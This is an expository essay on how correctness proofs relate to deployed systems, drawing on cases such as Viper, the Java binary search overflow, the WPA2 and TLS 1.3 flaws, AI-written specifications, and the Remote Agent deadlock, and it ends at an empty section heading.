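# The gap between the verified model and the deployed artefact in safety assurance

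## What a correctness proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. Alan Turing proved a small program correct on paper in the 1940s. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes later proofs about compilers, operating-system kernels and distributed systems. Each of these theorems is about a mathematical object, whereas the system in use is a file of machine instructions on a physical processor or, for a neural network, a set of trained numbers (its weights) inside serving software. A safety argument that rests on a proof therefore also depends on the mathematical object matching the system in use, which the proof alone does not establish.

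### From specification to hardware

Several descriptions of the same system lie between a requirement and a running machine, each more concrete than the last. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must do and what it may assume about its surroundings. For a sorting routine, it could require the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. A model is the mathematical object that a proof is about, such as a state machine, which is a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. Programmers write source code in a language such as C or Java, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a processor executes. The last level is the hardware, whose designers publish an instruction set architecture that specifies what each instruction must do. The deployed artefact is the binary running on its hardware.

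Proofs can cover everything from source code down to binaries and circuit designs, because these become mathematical objects once someone has defined exactly what their symbols mean. They can't cover the chip itself, which is a physical object. Even a formal definition of a processor's instructions is an idealised model of the processor, as Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*.

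In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy listed what can still go wrong with a program after it has been proved correct. The machine may break down, its manual may misdescribe it, the compiler may mistranslate the program, the proof-checking software may have a bug, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. McCarthy added that proof can also cover some of these, notably the correctness of the compiler and the agreement between a hardware design and its manual.

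McCarthy recalled that researchers had expected from the beginning that people would find correctness proofs too long and dull to check. Engineers therefore write them in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed logical rule. Ringer and colleagues confine their survey to assistants that satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the tool to produce a complete proof object that a small, separate program can check. The search for a proof can then use unreliable methods, because a bad step fails the final check. In Lee and Kang's *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (2026), language-model agents wrote most of the proofs, while the researchers designed the initial specifications, the implementation and the main intermediate claims. People still have to read the statement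 of the theorem, because Lean's strictest checking procedure, according to its reference manual, is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. Users have to trust that it is sound or find separate evidence. Its soundness is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything outside a proof that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold. The logical part of this base can be small. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it is just the source code of whichever checker the user runs. McCarthy argued that one verifier serves many proofs, so it is worth having people scrutinise it closely. This was his answer to the worry that each verifier needs another verifier to check it. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, and its *What the Proofs Assume* tells readers to worry about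 hardware and unproved code before worrying about the logic.

### Refinement

Proofs at different levels of the chain join through a relation called refinement. A concrete description refines an abstract one if every behaviour of the concrete description is also a behaviour of the abstract one. Write Beh(X) for the set of behaviours of X, where a behaviour is a sequence of externally visible events such as requests and responses. Then a program P refines a model M when

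Beh(P) ⊆ Beh(M).

The abstract model usually allows more behaviours than the program. A model of a scheduler may leave open which of two waiting tasks runs first, while the program picks one. The practical benefit, according to *Flexible Refinement Proofs in Separation Logic* (2021), is that any safety property (a property that something bad never happens) that holds for the abstract model also holds for the implementation. This follows because the program has no behaviour that the model lacks. Inclusion of finite behaviours is less useful for showing that something good eventually happens, because a program that stops at once and emits nothing satisfies it trivially.

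Refinement proofs compose only when the lower object of one is the upper object of the next. Suppose one team proves that M refines a specification S, and another proves that P refines M. Then Beh(P) ⊆ Beh(M) ⊆ Beh(S), so P refines S. If the second team instead worked from M′, a slightly different version of the model, both theorems are still true, but they don't imply that P refines S, because M′ may allow a behaviour that M excludes and S forbids. A proof that M′ refines M would restore that conclusion.

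Lee and Kang joined two proofs to verify a processor whose cores execute instructions out of order for speed. The processor implements RISC-V, an open instruction set whose definition has each core execute one instruction at a time. Lee and Kang used a simple in-order core as an intermediate step between the two. One proof shows that the fast core refines the simple core, and the other shows that any number of simple cores attached to a shared memory refine the architecture. Both proofs use the same definition of the simple core, so together they yield a theorem for any number of fast cores and any program. The theorem uses an abstract memory, so it would cover a real cache only after a separate proof that the cache meets the same memory specification.

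Viper was a British microprocessor of the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its designers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment described it at several levels of detail, and Avra Cohn at Cambridge carried out the proofs relating these descriptions. Cohn's 1989 paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* reported errors in the two most abstract descriptions, none of them evident in the manufactured chips. Manufacture had begun before Cohn started work on the second description, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design texts than the verifiers. That separation seems to have protected the chips from the errors, but it also meant that a flawless proof about the models would have given little assurance about the chips.

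Mismatches of this sort are a common source of bugs even when every team is careful. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) trace them to developers of adjacent layers making subtly different assumptions. To prevent this, they proved both layers against one formal model of the interface. Their single machine-checked theorem covers a whole small system, including the application, device drivers, compiler and processor, and they noted that few projects had tried this.

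### If the assumptions hold

A correctness theorem is an implication: if assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold, then property P holds. Cohn's analysis of Viper's more detailed "block model", for example, had to assume that nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out never fired. Such assumptions are explicit in the formal statement but are easily left out of summaries, as in the promotional material Cohn quoted, which offered "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification. If an assumption fails in practice, the theorem remains true but no longer supports any conclusion about the machine.

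How closely a model must match the machine depends on the property being proved. Murray and van Oorschot examined a formal model of ARM processors that researchers had used to prove that one process cannot leak information to another. The ARM manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", meaning they can change from moment to moment, whereas the model gives them one fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot judged this difference harmless for the isolation theorem. However, one could almost certainly use the same model to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, and that theorem would be useless for predicting how a chip behaves.

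### Binary search over two kinds of integer

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by keeping two positions, low and high, that bracket the part still to search. It looks at the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. The correctness argument needs the lemma that, for all integers low ≤ high, (low + high) / 2, rounded down, lies between low and high. Jon Bentley presented a version of the program with a correctness proof in *Programming Pearls*, and Joshua Bloch wrote a version for Java's standard library. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that both contained the same bug, which had been in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

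Java's ordinary integers have 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,200,000,000 and high is 1,300,000,000, their sum is 2,500,000,000, which is too large. Java keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here means subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296), and the result is −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648. Java arrays have no negative positions, so the program stops with an error. Bloch's repair computes low + (high − low) / 2 instead. With the same inputs it gives 1,200,000,000 + 50,000,000 = 1,250,000,000, and no intermediate value leaves the permitted range.

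The argument about the midpoint contains no invalid step, so a sound checker working with mathematical integers would correctly accept it. But the proof is about a different object from the Java program, because "+" in the lemma and "+" in the program are different operations. *A survey of binary search* mentions numerous discussions about whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type.

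Another way to close the gap, besides changing the program, is to assume that the array has at most 2³⁰ elements (1,073,741,824), since the sum then always fits. Bloch notes that arrays near that size were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. An unwritten assumption had held for years and then became false, with no change to the code. Bloch's first repair for C had a related problem. It added two signed integers and relied on the result of the overflow, but Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that the C standard leaves that result undefined. A proof that assumes Java's wrap-around would therefore not cover a C version of the program.

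Numbers with fractions raise the same difficulty, even in ordinary calculations. Computers usually hold them in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits, and round any result that does not fit. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not 16,777,217. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. The grouping of additions makes no difference with real numbers, so a proof about real numbers need not hold exactly for a floating-point program, and the size of the error can depend on the order in which the software adds.

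### Fetzer's objection and the replies

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) used the distinction between a program in a proof and a program in a machine to argue against program verification as a whole. Algorithms are logical structures and can be the subject of deductive proof, he argued, but programs are causal models of those structures and cannot. A running program is part of a physical system, and people know how physical systems behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". His main target was the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text.

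In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) protested that Fetzer was attacking a straw man, because the technical literature stated the limits of proofs carefully and nobody promised an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. Fetzer replied that absolute verification is conclusive but cannot apply to causal systems, that the relative verification which can apply to them is inconclusive, and that the danger lay in confusing the two. The letter is right about much of the technical literature, but Viper's advertising made the kind of claim that worried Fetzer.

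Other critics accepted the distinction but denied that much followed from it. The logician Jon Barwise reported the reply of Bevier, Smith and Young in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, his review of the exchange for mathematicians. They argued that if a computer is modelled down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between a physical gate and its Boolean function is very small, and that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. Barwise blamed much of the quarrel on a "Fallacy of Identification", the habit of treating a mathematical model as the thing it models. On this view, program verification is applied mathematics, and how far its theorems can be trusted depends on how well the model fits. Barwise thought the fit was better than average for computers, which people build and understand, and far worse for a computer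 system's users and surroundings.

McCarthy made a similar argument using the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether the program issues the right instructions for its inputs is a purely mathematical question. A proof that the aircraft will land safely also needs a theory of how pilots, sensors and aeroplanes behave, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that theory.

These replies concede Fetzer's premise, and I see no way around it: no deduction ends in a fact about a physical machine.

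A proof can reduce how much people have to establish by other means. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's developers, said in 2009 that the kernel's proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" (quoted by Murray and van Oorschot). An evaluator can then concentrate on the proof's assumptions and choose a suitable method for each, such as testing the instruction model against real chips and reviewing unproved code by hand.

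Testing still has a role alongside proof. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's case works only against someone who would abandon testing altogether, and lists what seL4's developers still test, including the kernel's speed and whether its interface is what they intended. At least one prominent advocate of verification, McCarthy, came close to abandoning testing. He wrote that the goal of program verification was to eliminate testing programs on cases, in the same essay that lists the ways a verified program can fail.

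A proof also saves reviewers less work when its assumptions are built into a model instead of listed. The formal ARM model that Murray and van Oorschot examined is around 7,000 lines long, and they found how it treats unknown values only by reading the definitions closely. Theorem statements can also be hard to understand. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it in two lectures.

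## When the specification omits what matters

A correct proof can establish less than its readers expect, because it shows only that a program meets its written specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, so that out[i] ≤ out[j] for any positions i < j. A sound verifier will accept a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two positions to compare and so meets the requirement.

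The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that each value appears as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only the same set of values would allow a function to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. For whole numbers, requiring a sorted permutation leaves exactly one acceptable output for each input. For customer records sorted by surname, there can be more than one, because two people called Smith can come out in either order. If another program relies on records with the same surname staying in their original order, the specification must require that too.

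The empty list is accepted because the specification lacks a property. A specification can also contain a wrong property, such as descending order where the customer wanted ascending, or depend on a false assumption about the system's surroundings or its attackers. The ARM isolation theorem that Murray and van Oorschot examined assumes that attackers cannot measure how long operations take, because its model includes registers, memory and some other processor state, but not time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attackers who can.

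For a single function, programmers usually write the assumptions as a precondition P(x), which defines the permitted inputs x. They write the required properties as a postcondition Q(x, y), which defines the acceptable outputs y for each input. A program C is correct if P(x) implies Q(x, C(x)) for every input x. If no input satisfies P, every program is correct and the specification is vacuous.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of binary search to show how each part can go wrong. The program must return the leftmost position of a value in a sorted array, counting from zero, or −1 if the value is absent.

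| Faulty specification | Case it gets wrong | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires each item to be strictly larger than the one before | Excludes the valid array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | The proof does not cover arrays with repeated values |
| The precondition checks only the array's length | Admits the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] | A correct binary search fails to verify |
| The postcondition does not allow −1 | Rejects the right answer when the value is absent | A correct binary search fails to verify |
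| The postcondition accepts any position that holds the value | Accepts position 3 for the value 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A program that returns the wrong match verifies |

A precondition that is too strict and a postcondition that is too loose are the dangerous errors, because they can let a faulty program pass verification. People tend to discover the opposite errors, a precondition that is too loose or a postcondition that is too strict, when they try to verify a correct program and fail.

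### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a security protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. Its four-way handshake lets a device and an access point agree on a fresh session key, starting from a secret they already share, such as the Wi-Fi password. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe an ideal run as follows:

1. The access point sends the device a fresh random value.
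2. The device generates its own random value and computes the session key from the shared secret and both values. It sends its value back with a code that only someone who knows the key could have computed.
3. The access point computes the same key, checks the code and sends a second key, for broadcast traffic, encrypted with the session key.
4. The device installs both keys and sends a confirmation. The access point then installs the session key too.

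The standard distinguishes between deriving a key and installing it. A party that has derived a key knows it, but can encrypt traffic with it only after installing it. Installation also sets a counter to zero. The counter goes up with every message, and its value serves as a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. If it is reused, an attacker can decrypt messages.

By 2017 researchers had published proofs about both the handshake and the encryption. He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, had analysed the handshake. According to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), they found that it produces a secret and strong key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other proofs showed that the encryption methods were highly secure, provided that nonces never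 repeat. The two results have this form:

- handshake ⇒ the key is secret
- the key is secret, and no nonce repeats ⇒ the messages are secret

Concluding that the handshake keeps messages secret also requires showing that it never lets a nonce repeat. Nobody had proved this, and it was false. Because networks lose messages, an access point resends its third message if it gets no confirmation. Under the standard, a device that had already installed the session key would install it again when it received the repeated message, resetting the nonce counter to zero. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could force this. The key itself stayed secret, so their finding contradicted neither theorem. Vanhoef's conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), list both proofs among the reasons the handshake had appeared secure, along with more than a decade in which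 the only known attacks involved guessing the password.

Cremers and colleagues found three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which would have hidden the flaw. The analysis did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption. It treated the handshake as a fixed sequence of messages, without the returns to earlier steps that the standard allows. It also included only one of the protocol's counters, the one for the group key, and stated that this counter always increases, which is not true of every device that follows the standard.

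Only informal arguments supported the first repairs. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around their own countermeasures and the slightly different one that the IEEE, the standards body, had adopted. Cremers and colleagues then built a model that includes repeated messages, group key renewal, a power-saving sleep mode and the encryption itself. As a worst case, they assumed that an attacker learns the key if a nonce is reused even once. Without the later patches, the attacks appear in the model. They used about 70 lemmas to prove that, with the patches, the keys stay secret and each side has run the handshake with its apparent partner. They left open whether an attacker could still make a device reinstall a group key, which could let the attacker replay broadcast messages. Their result concerns the standard's design, so it does not cover Kr00k, a flaw in some Wi-Fi chips that kept transmitting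 after a disconnection.

### The Selfie attack on TLS 1.3

TLS is the protocol behind secure web connections, and researchers produced security proofs for version 1.3 while others were still designing it. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* reported a flaw in the protocol's pre-shared key option. A server normally proves its identity with a certificate, but TLS 1.3 also lets two parties use a pre-shared key, a secret they obtained in advance. A party that receives a message authenticated with this key concludes that the other holder sent it.

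But the receiver also holds the key. In some networks each machine acts as both client and server, so an attacker can reflect a client's messages back to the same machine. The client then completes a handshake with itself instead of its partner, without detecting the difference. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, and found that the existing proofs had missed it because of a gap in their assumptions.

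*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), a blog post by a co-author of some of the earlier models, identifies two errors in those models. The symbolic models, which treat cryptographic operations as ideal symbols, checked too weak a property. They counted authentication as correct even if the key authenticated the client to itself instead of to the server. The computational models, which support more detailed cryptographic proofs, covered only keys that one client shared with one server. The TLS 1.3 standard did not impose this restriction, so these models included a protection that the real protocol lacked.

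The post argues that Selfie is no reason to think less of the proofs, because their designers had aimed at far more damaging attacks and had documented the scope of their work. It adds that a client connected to itself would almost certainly receive meaningless data and drop the connection. That second point holds only when a machine is connected to itself. *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) treats Selfie as a special case of a wider problem. If several machines share one key, an outsider can divert machine A's connection from B to C without A detecting it. If B and C run the same service, the data could look normal.

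Housley and colleagues wrote the missing assumption into their guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the TLS standard. Under this guidance, operators must restrict each key to one client and one server unless they take other precautions, such as having the two sides exchange identifiers after the handshake. Housley and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a key more widely is sometimes unavoidable.

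Researchers sometimes change a protocol to make a proof possible. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of WireGuard, a protocol for private networks. Dowling and Paterson added a message to it so that they could analyse the key exchange separately with standard techniques. Their proof applies to the modified protocol and leaves open what it means for the original.

### Checking a specification

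No proof can show that a specification matches what people want, because their wishes are not a formal object. Engineers can still find many errors by testing the specification itself.

One way to check a specification is to prove consequences that should follow from it. A sorting specification should imply that the output is as long as the input, and that each list of whole numbers has only one correct output. A specification that requires only ascending order fails both tests, since it accepts both [] and [1] for any input. Proving that some realistic input satisfies the precondition also rules out a vacuous specification. For a security protocol, researchers can remove a known protection from the model and check that the attack it prevents then appears, as Cremers and colleagues did with the WPA2 patches.

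Engineers can test an executable specification on examples with known answers, including wrong outputs that it should reject. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen checked their formal model of ARM instructions extensively against real processors in this way. Such tests cover only the cases they include.

A more demanding test of a specification is to use it in a proof about a client, a program that depends on it. Suppose a lookup program sorts a list and then runs a binary search on the result, and its author wants to prove that it finds a value exactly when the original list contains that value. A sorting specification that requires only ascending order is enough to show that the search works on the sorted list. But the author cannot connect that result to the original list without knowing that sorting preserved the items, so the proof fails at the step that needs the missing property. The test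 exposes only omissions that matter to the client. This lookup program would work equally well with a sorting routine that drops duplicates, so its proof would not expose a specification that allows this. When one theorem covers a whole system, as in the embedded system verified by Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, every internal specification is tested this way, and people have to judge only the outermost one.

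That judgement requires independent review. Outsiders found the problems in WPA2 and TLS 1.3, and specification errors have also turned up in the verified cryptographic library libcrux and in IronFleet, a set of verified distributed systems. Murray and van Oorschot note that few people outside certification laboratories have an incentive to check whether a proof's assumptions hold in practice, and that non-experts cannot do so. Reviewers also need a written requirement to compare with the formal one, and nobody has produced such a requirement for most of what a trained neural network does.

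### Specifications written by AI systems

Language models now write specifications in addition to code and proofs. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but no tool can definitively determine whether a specification matches its user's intent. It is easy to check that a specification is well-formed, but passing that check is little evidence that it means what the user intended. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 tasks, and between 85% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well-formed.

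Agarwal and colleagues ran specifications to test whether they captured the intended meaning. They had AI agents write specifications for 581 programming competition problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every test, including inputs that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, three other frontier models on 51.1–57.8% and open-source models on 21.5–25.5%. Agents often failed even on problems for which they could write correct code.

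These pass rates are best treated as upper limits, because they fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues made the tests more numerous and varied. The failures include specifications that accept wrong outputs and ones that reject right outputs, so 22.2% is not the rate at which the best model's specifications were too weak. Judging the specifications with a language model was less reliable than running them, and missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

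A more direct way to measure weakness is to plant bugs in a correct program and see whether the specification rejects the result. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) did this with assertions, conditions that a program checks as it runs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open-weight model, scored 0.89 for assertions that could run and 0.63 for assertions that held on correct programs, but only 0.26 for rejecting the buggy versions. One typical weak assertion requires a list's length to be at least zero, which is true of every list. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) also measured weakness, using a verifier to look for violations in faulty programs that ChatGPT had written. In both cases, the score depends on which bugs the programs contain.

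Tests of the postcondition alone can miss a vacuous specification. Nair and colleagues wrote one by hand whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition rejected every required input. The example does not show how often AI systems make this mistake. *Spec-Harness* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring preconditions and postconditions separately.

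Some very low success rates partly reflect other difficulties. The CLEVER benchmark requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a reference, and *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) attributes poor results on such tasks to the difficulty of the proofs. Failing to find a proof does not show that the specifications differ. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), 25 open-weight models wrote specifications in TLA+, a language for describing system designs. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of 650 attempts passed an automatic check of the design's possible states. The other three methods scored zero because of missing modules and directory conflicts, so their scores do not measure whether the specifications captured the requirements.

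A specification can also copy mistakes from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a written requirement and an implementation, which was sometimes incorrect. Its manual review had a separate category, "misled", for specifications that followed the implementation where it departed from the requirement. A faulty program can then pass verification because the specification includes its bug as required behaviour.

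## From a checked design to the program that runs

Even when the specification is right and a design satisfies it, the program may not behave like the design. Model checking automatically examines designs and, with some tools, programs. The tool starts from a system's initial state and follows every possible next step until it reaches a state that violates the required property or runs out of new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead there. If it finds none, the result covers only what the tool explored, which may be a short model, a translation of the source code or the program itself.

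The method suits concurrent programs, in which several tasks take turns running. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and ordinary testing gives little control over which one occurs.

### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA put an autonomous controller called the Remote Agent in charge of Deep Space 1, an experimental spacecraft. Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the controller with SPIN, a model checker for models written in Promela. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both the check and the flight.

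The group examined the Executive, the component that runs the spacecraft's tasks. If a task needs the camera to be on, it first locks that property in a table so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background process, the daemon, compares the table with a database of the spacecraft's actual condition and acts if a locked property no longer holds. The group turned about 3,000 lines of LISP into 500 lines of Promela by hand. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details and allowed only a few tasks and properties. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one week.

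The analysis checked two requirements: that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked property fails, every task relying on it stops. It found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made some code run twice.

One of the errors involved the daemon's way of going to sleep. Every event has a counter that goes up when the event occurs. Before sleeping, the daemon compares the counters with the total it last recorded, so that it does not sleep through a change. The check fails if the steps happen in this order:

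1. The daemon examines the lock table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It compares the counters with its recorded total. They match, so its next instruction is to wait for an event.
3. Before the daemon executes that instruction, a locked property fails. The event's counter goes up, but the daemon is not yet waiting, so the signal does not wake it.
4. The daemon starts to wait, and the failure goes undetected.

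The group suggested putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

Every error found in the model was also in the LISP program. Finding no errors in the model would have been weaker evidence about the program, because the model was an informal simplification of it, and simplifying the program could have removed an error.

The Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but the Executive had stopped. The spacecraft was 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN*. Two tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could send. The cause was the same error as in 1997, this time in a different part of the code. An event had arrived after a task made its test but before it began to wait, and no critical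 section enclosed the two steps. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had never produced that timing.

The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday. They also wrote a patch, but the mission decided not to send it because it had received too little testing and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

Meanwhile the Ames group gave itself a weekend to find the error. It knew only that communication between a planning process and an Executive process had failed. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others wrote a small Java model of those lines and ran it through Java PathFinder, which then worked by translating Java into Promela for SPIN. The tool reported the deadlock. Members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the experiment is better evidence that a model checker can confirm a well-founded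 suspicion than that it can find an unknown bug in a large program.

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 check missed the error. The check was meant to evaluate the technology, and the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole Executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the check ended, so even a complete proof of the 1997 program would not have covered it.

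### Ways to connect a model to code

Tools differ in what they explore and what they leave out. Most need stubs, short pieces of code that stand in for missing parts such as the operating system.

| Method | What the tool explores | What is missing | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model (SPIN, TLA+) | Every state of the model | Whatever its author omitted | The model has the property. Whether the program matches it is a separate question |
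| Model extracted from source (early Java PathFinder) | Every state of a translation | Unsupported language features, large ranges of data | The program has the property if the translation and any simplifications preserve its errors |
| Running program (VeriSoft, later Java PathFinder) | Real executions under many schedules | The real environment, where stubs replace it | No violation for the inputs and schedules explored |
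| Abstraction refined by counterexamples (SLAM) | A simplified program with at least the original's behaviours | Most exact values, the real operating system | Every execution has the property if the simplification and stubs are right |
| Bounded checking (CBMC) | All permitted inputs, up to a fixed number of loop iterations | Longer executions | No violation within the limit |

Programmers can still make mistakes when they implement a hand-written model that has been thoroughly proved. Raft, a protocol that keeps several copies of a system's data in agreement, has a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof. Yet Lim, Primi and Padhye, writing for Antithesis, a company that sells testing, report bugs in every Raft implementation they tested. When a network connection broke, copies could apply different commands.

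The worst bug in HashiCorp's Raft implementation came from a shortcut that handles heartbeats, the short messages that show a leader is active, on a separate thread. Raft's design assumes that a machine finishes handling one message before it starts on another, and the rest of HashiCorp's code mostly works this way. Raft also numbers each leader's period in office, called a term. Suppose machine A still acts as leader for term 5 after B has become leader for term 6. While A is preparing a log entry for command X, B's heartbeat arrives and the separate thread changes A's term to 6. A then labels X with term 6 and sends it out, although only B may create entries for that term. Some machines store X and others store B's entry in the same position, and Raft treats the two entries as identical because their positions and terms match. Checking the protocol's model could not have found this bug,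 because the model has no step in which a heartbeat interrupts other work.

*Model Checking Programs* argues for checking code as well as designs, because many deadlocks arise at a level of detail that designs leave out. Extracting a model automatically keeps more of this detail and avoids transcription mistakes, but the program often has too many states to explore. In their weekend analysis of Remote Agent, Havelund and colleagues made the event counter cycle through 0, 1 and 2. After three events the counter returns to its old value, so a task in the model may wait where the real task would continue. Nobody had proved that the simplified model would keep the program's errors.

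They later built a tool that simplifies programs more safely. It removes the counters and keeps only true-or-false facts, such as "the task's recorded count equals the event's count". If that fact is true and the event's counter goes up, the fact becomes false. Where the remaining facts do not determine whether a fact is now true or false, the model checker tries both. The simplified program therefore has all the original's behaviours and perhaps some extra ones. If the checker finds no violation in the simplified program, the original has none either, but a violation it does find may be a false alarm.

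SLAM, which Microsoft researchers developed for Windows device drivers, uses false alarms to choose which facts about a program to track. For example, a loop might acquire a lock, copy a number n into old, and check for a request. If it finds one, it releases the lock and adds 1 to n. The loop repeats as long as n differs from old, and afterwards the program releases the lock. A first simplification that ignores n allows the loop to repeat without a request, so the program seems to acquire a lock it already holds. SLAM checks this path against the original code and finds it impossible, because n differs from old only after a request, when the program has released the lock. It then adds the fact "n equals old" and tries again, which removes the false alarm. This process may not terminate for every program, because SLAM can keep needing new facts.

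VeriSoft, from Bell Labs, avoids building a model by running the program's actual processes and controlling the order in which they run. It does not store the states it has visited, so it explores another order by running the program again, and it normally stops each run at a chosen depth. Later versions of Java PathFinder run compiled Java in a virtual machine that can save a state and return to it. Neither method requires translating the program into a modelling language, but both will miss any bug that depends on a lost message if the network is replaced by a stub that never loses messages.

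### Bounded checking

Bounded model checking was introduced in 1999 to find bugs in short executions. The tool described in *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) unrolls the program k times, negates the required property and gives the resulting formula to a solver. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values describe an execution that violates the property.

Suppose an array has four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and this loop fills it with zeros. The input n can be any whole number from 0 to 5.

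```
i = 0
while i < n:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The loop is safe if i is less than 4 at every write. With k = 4, the tool makes four copies of the loop body and gives each value of i its own name:

- i₀ = 0, i₁ = i₀ + 1, i₂ = i₁ + 1, i₃ = i₂ + 1
- 0 ≤ n ≤ 5
- at least one of these holds: (i₀ < n and i₀ ≥ 4), (i₁ < n and i₁ ≥ 4), (i₂ < n and i₂ ≥ 4), (i₃ < n and i₃ ≥ 4)

In each pair, the first condition means that the loop body runs, and the second means that it writes outside the array. The four values of i are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so no choice of n makes both conditions in any pair true. The tool therefore reports no violation, even though the program has a bug.

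With k = 5, the formula gains i₄ = i₃ + 1 = 4 and the pair (i₄ < n and i₄ ≥ 4). Setting n = 5 makes the formula true. The bug occurs in the fifth iteration, so a limit of four iterations could not reveal it.

CBMC, a widely used bounded checker for C, can also test whether its limit was high enough. After four iterations, it checks whether the loop could continue, which here requires 4 < n. This is true when n = 5, so CBMC reports that the limit is too low. If n could never exceed 4, the check would succeed, and the clean result would cover every execution of the loop.

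Another way past the limit is k-induction. The tool proves that the property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k consecutive steps, it also holds for the next. Together these prove the property for executions of any length. ESBMC, the verifier that Dantas and colleagues develop and survey, combines k-induction with bounded checking.

For concurrent programs, ESBMC also limits how often execution switches between tasks. The Remote Agent deadlock requires at least two switches, one away from the waiting task between its test and its wait, and one back. A search limited to one switch would miss it.

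A clean result also depends on the verifier being correct, whether it checks a device driver or neural network code. The annual competition SV-COMP runs verifiers on programs with known answers. A verifier gains two points for correctly reporting that a program is safe and loses 32 for wrongly reporting it. Dantas and colleagues count 35 SV-COMP awards for the verifier ESBMC, but awards depend on total scores, so winning one does not mean a tool made no mistakes.

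### Trace validation and a payment system

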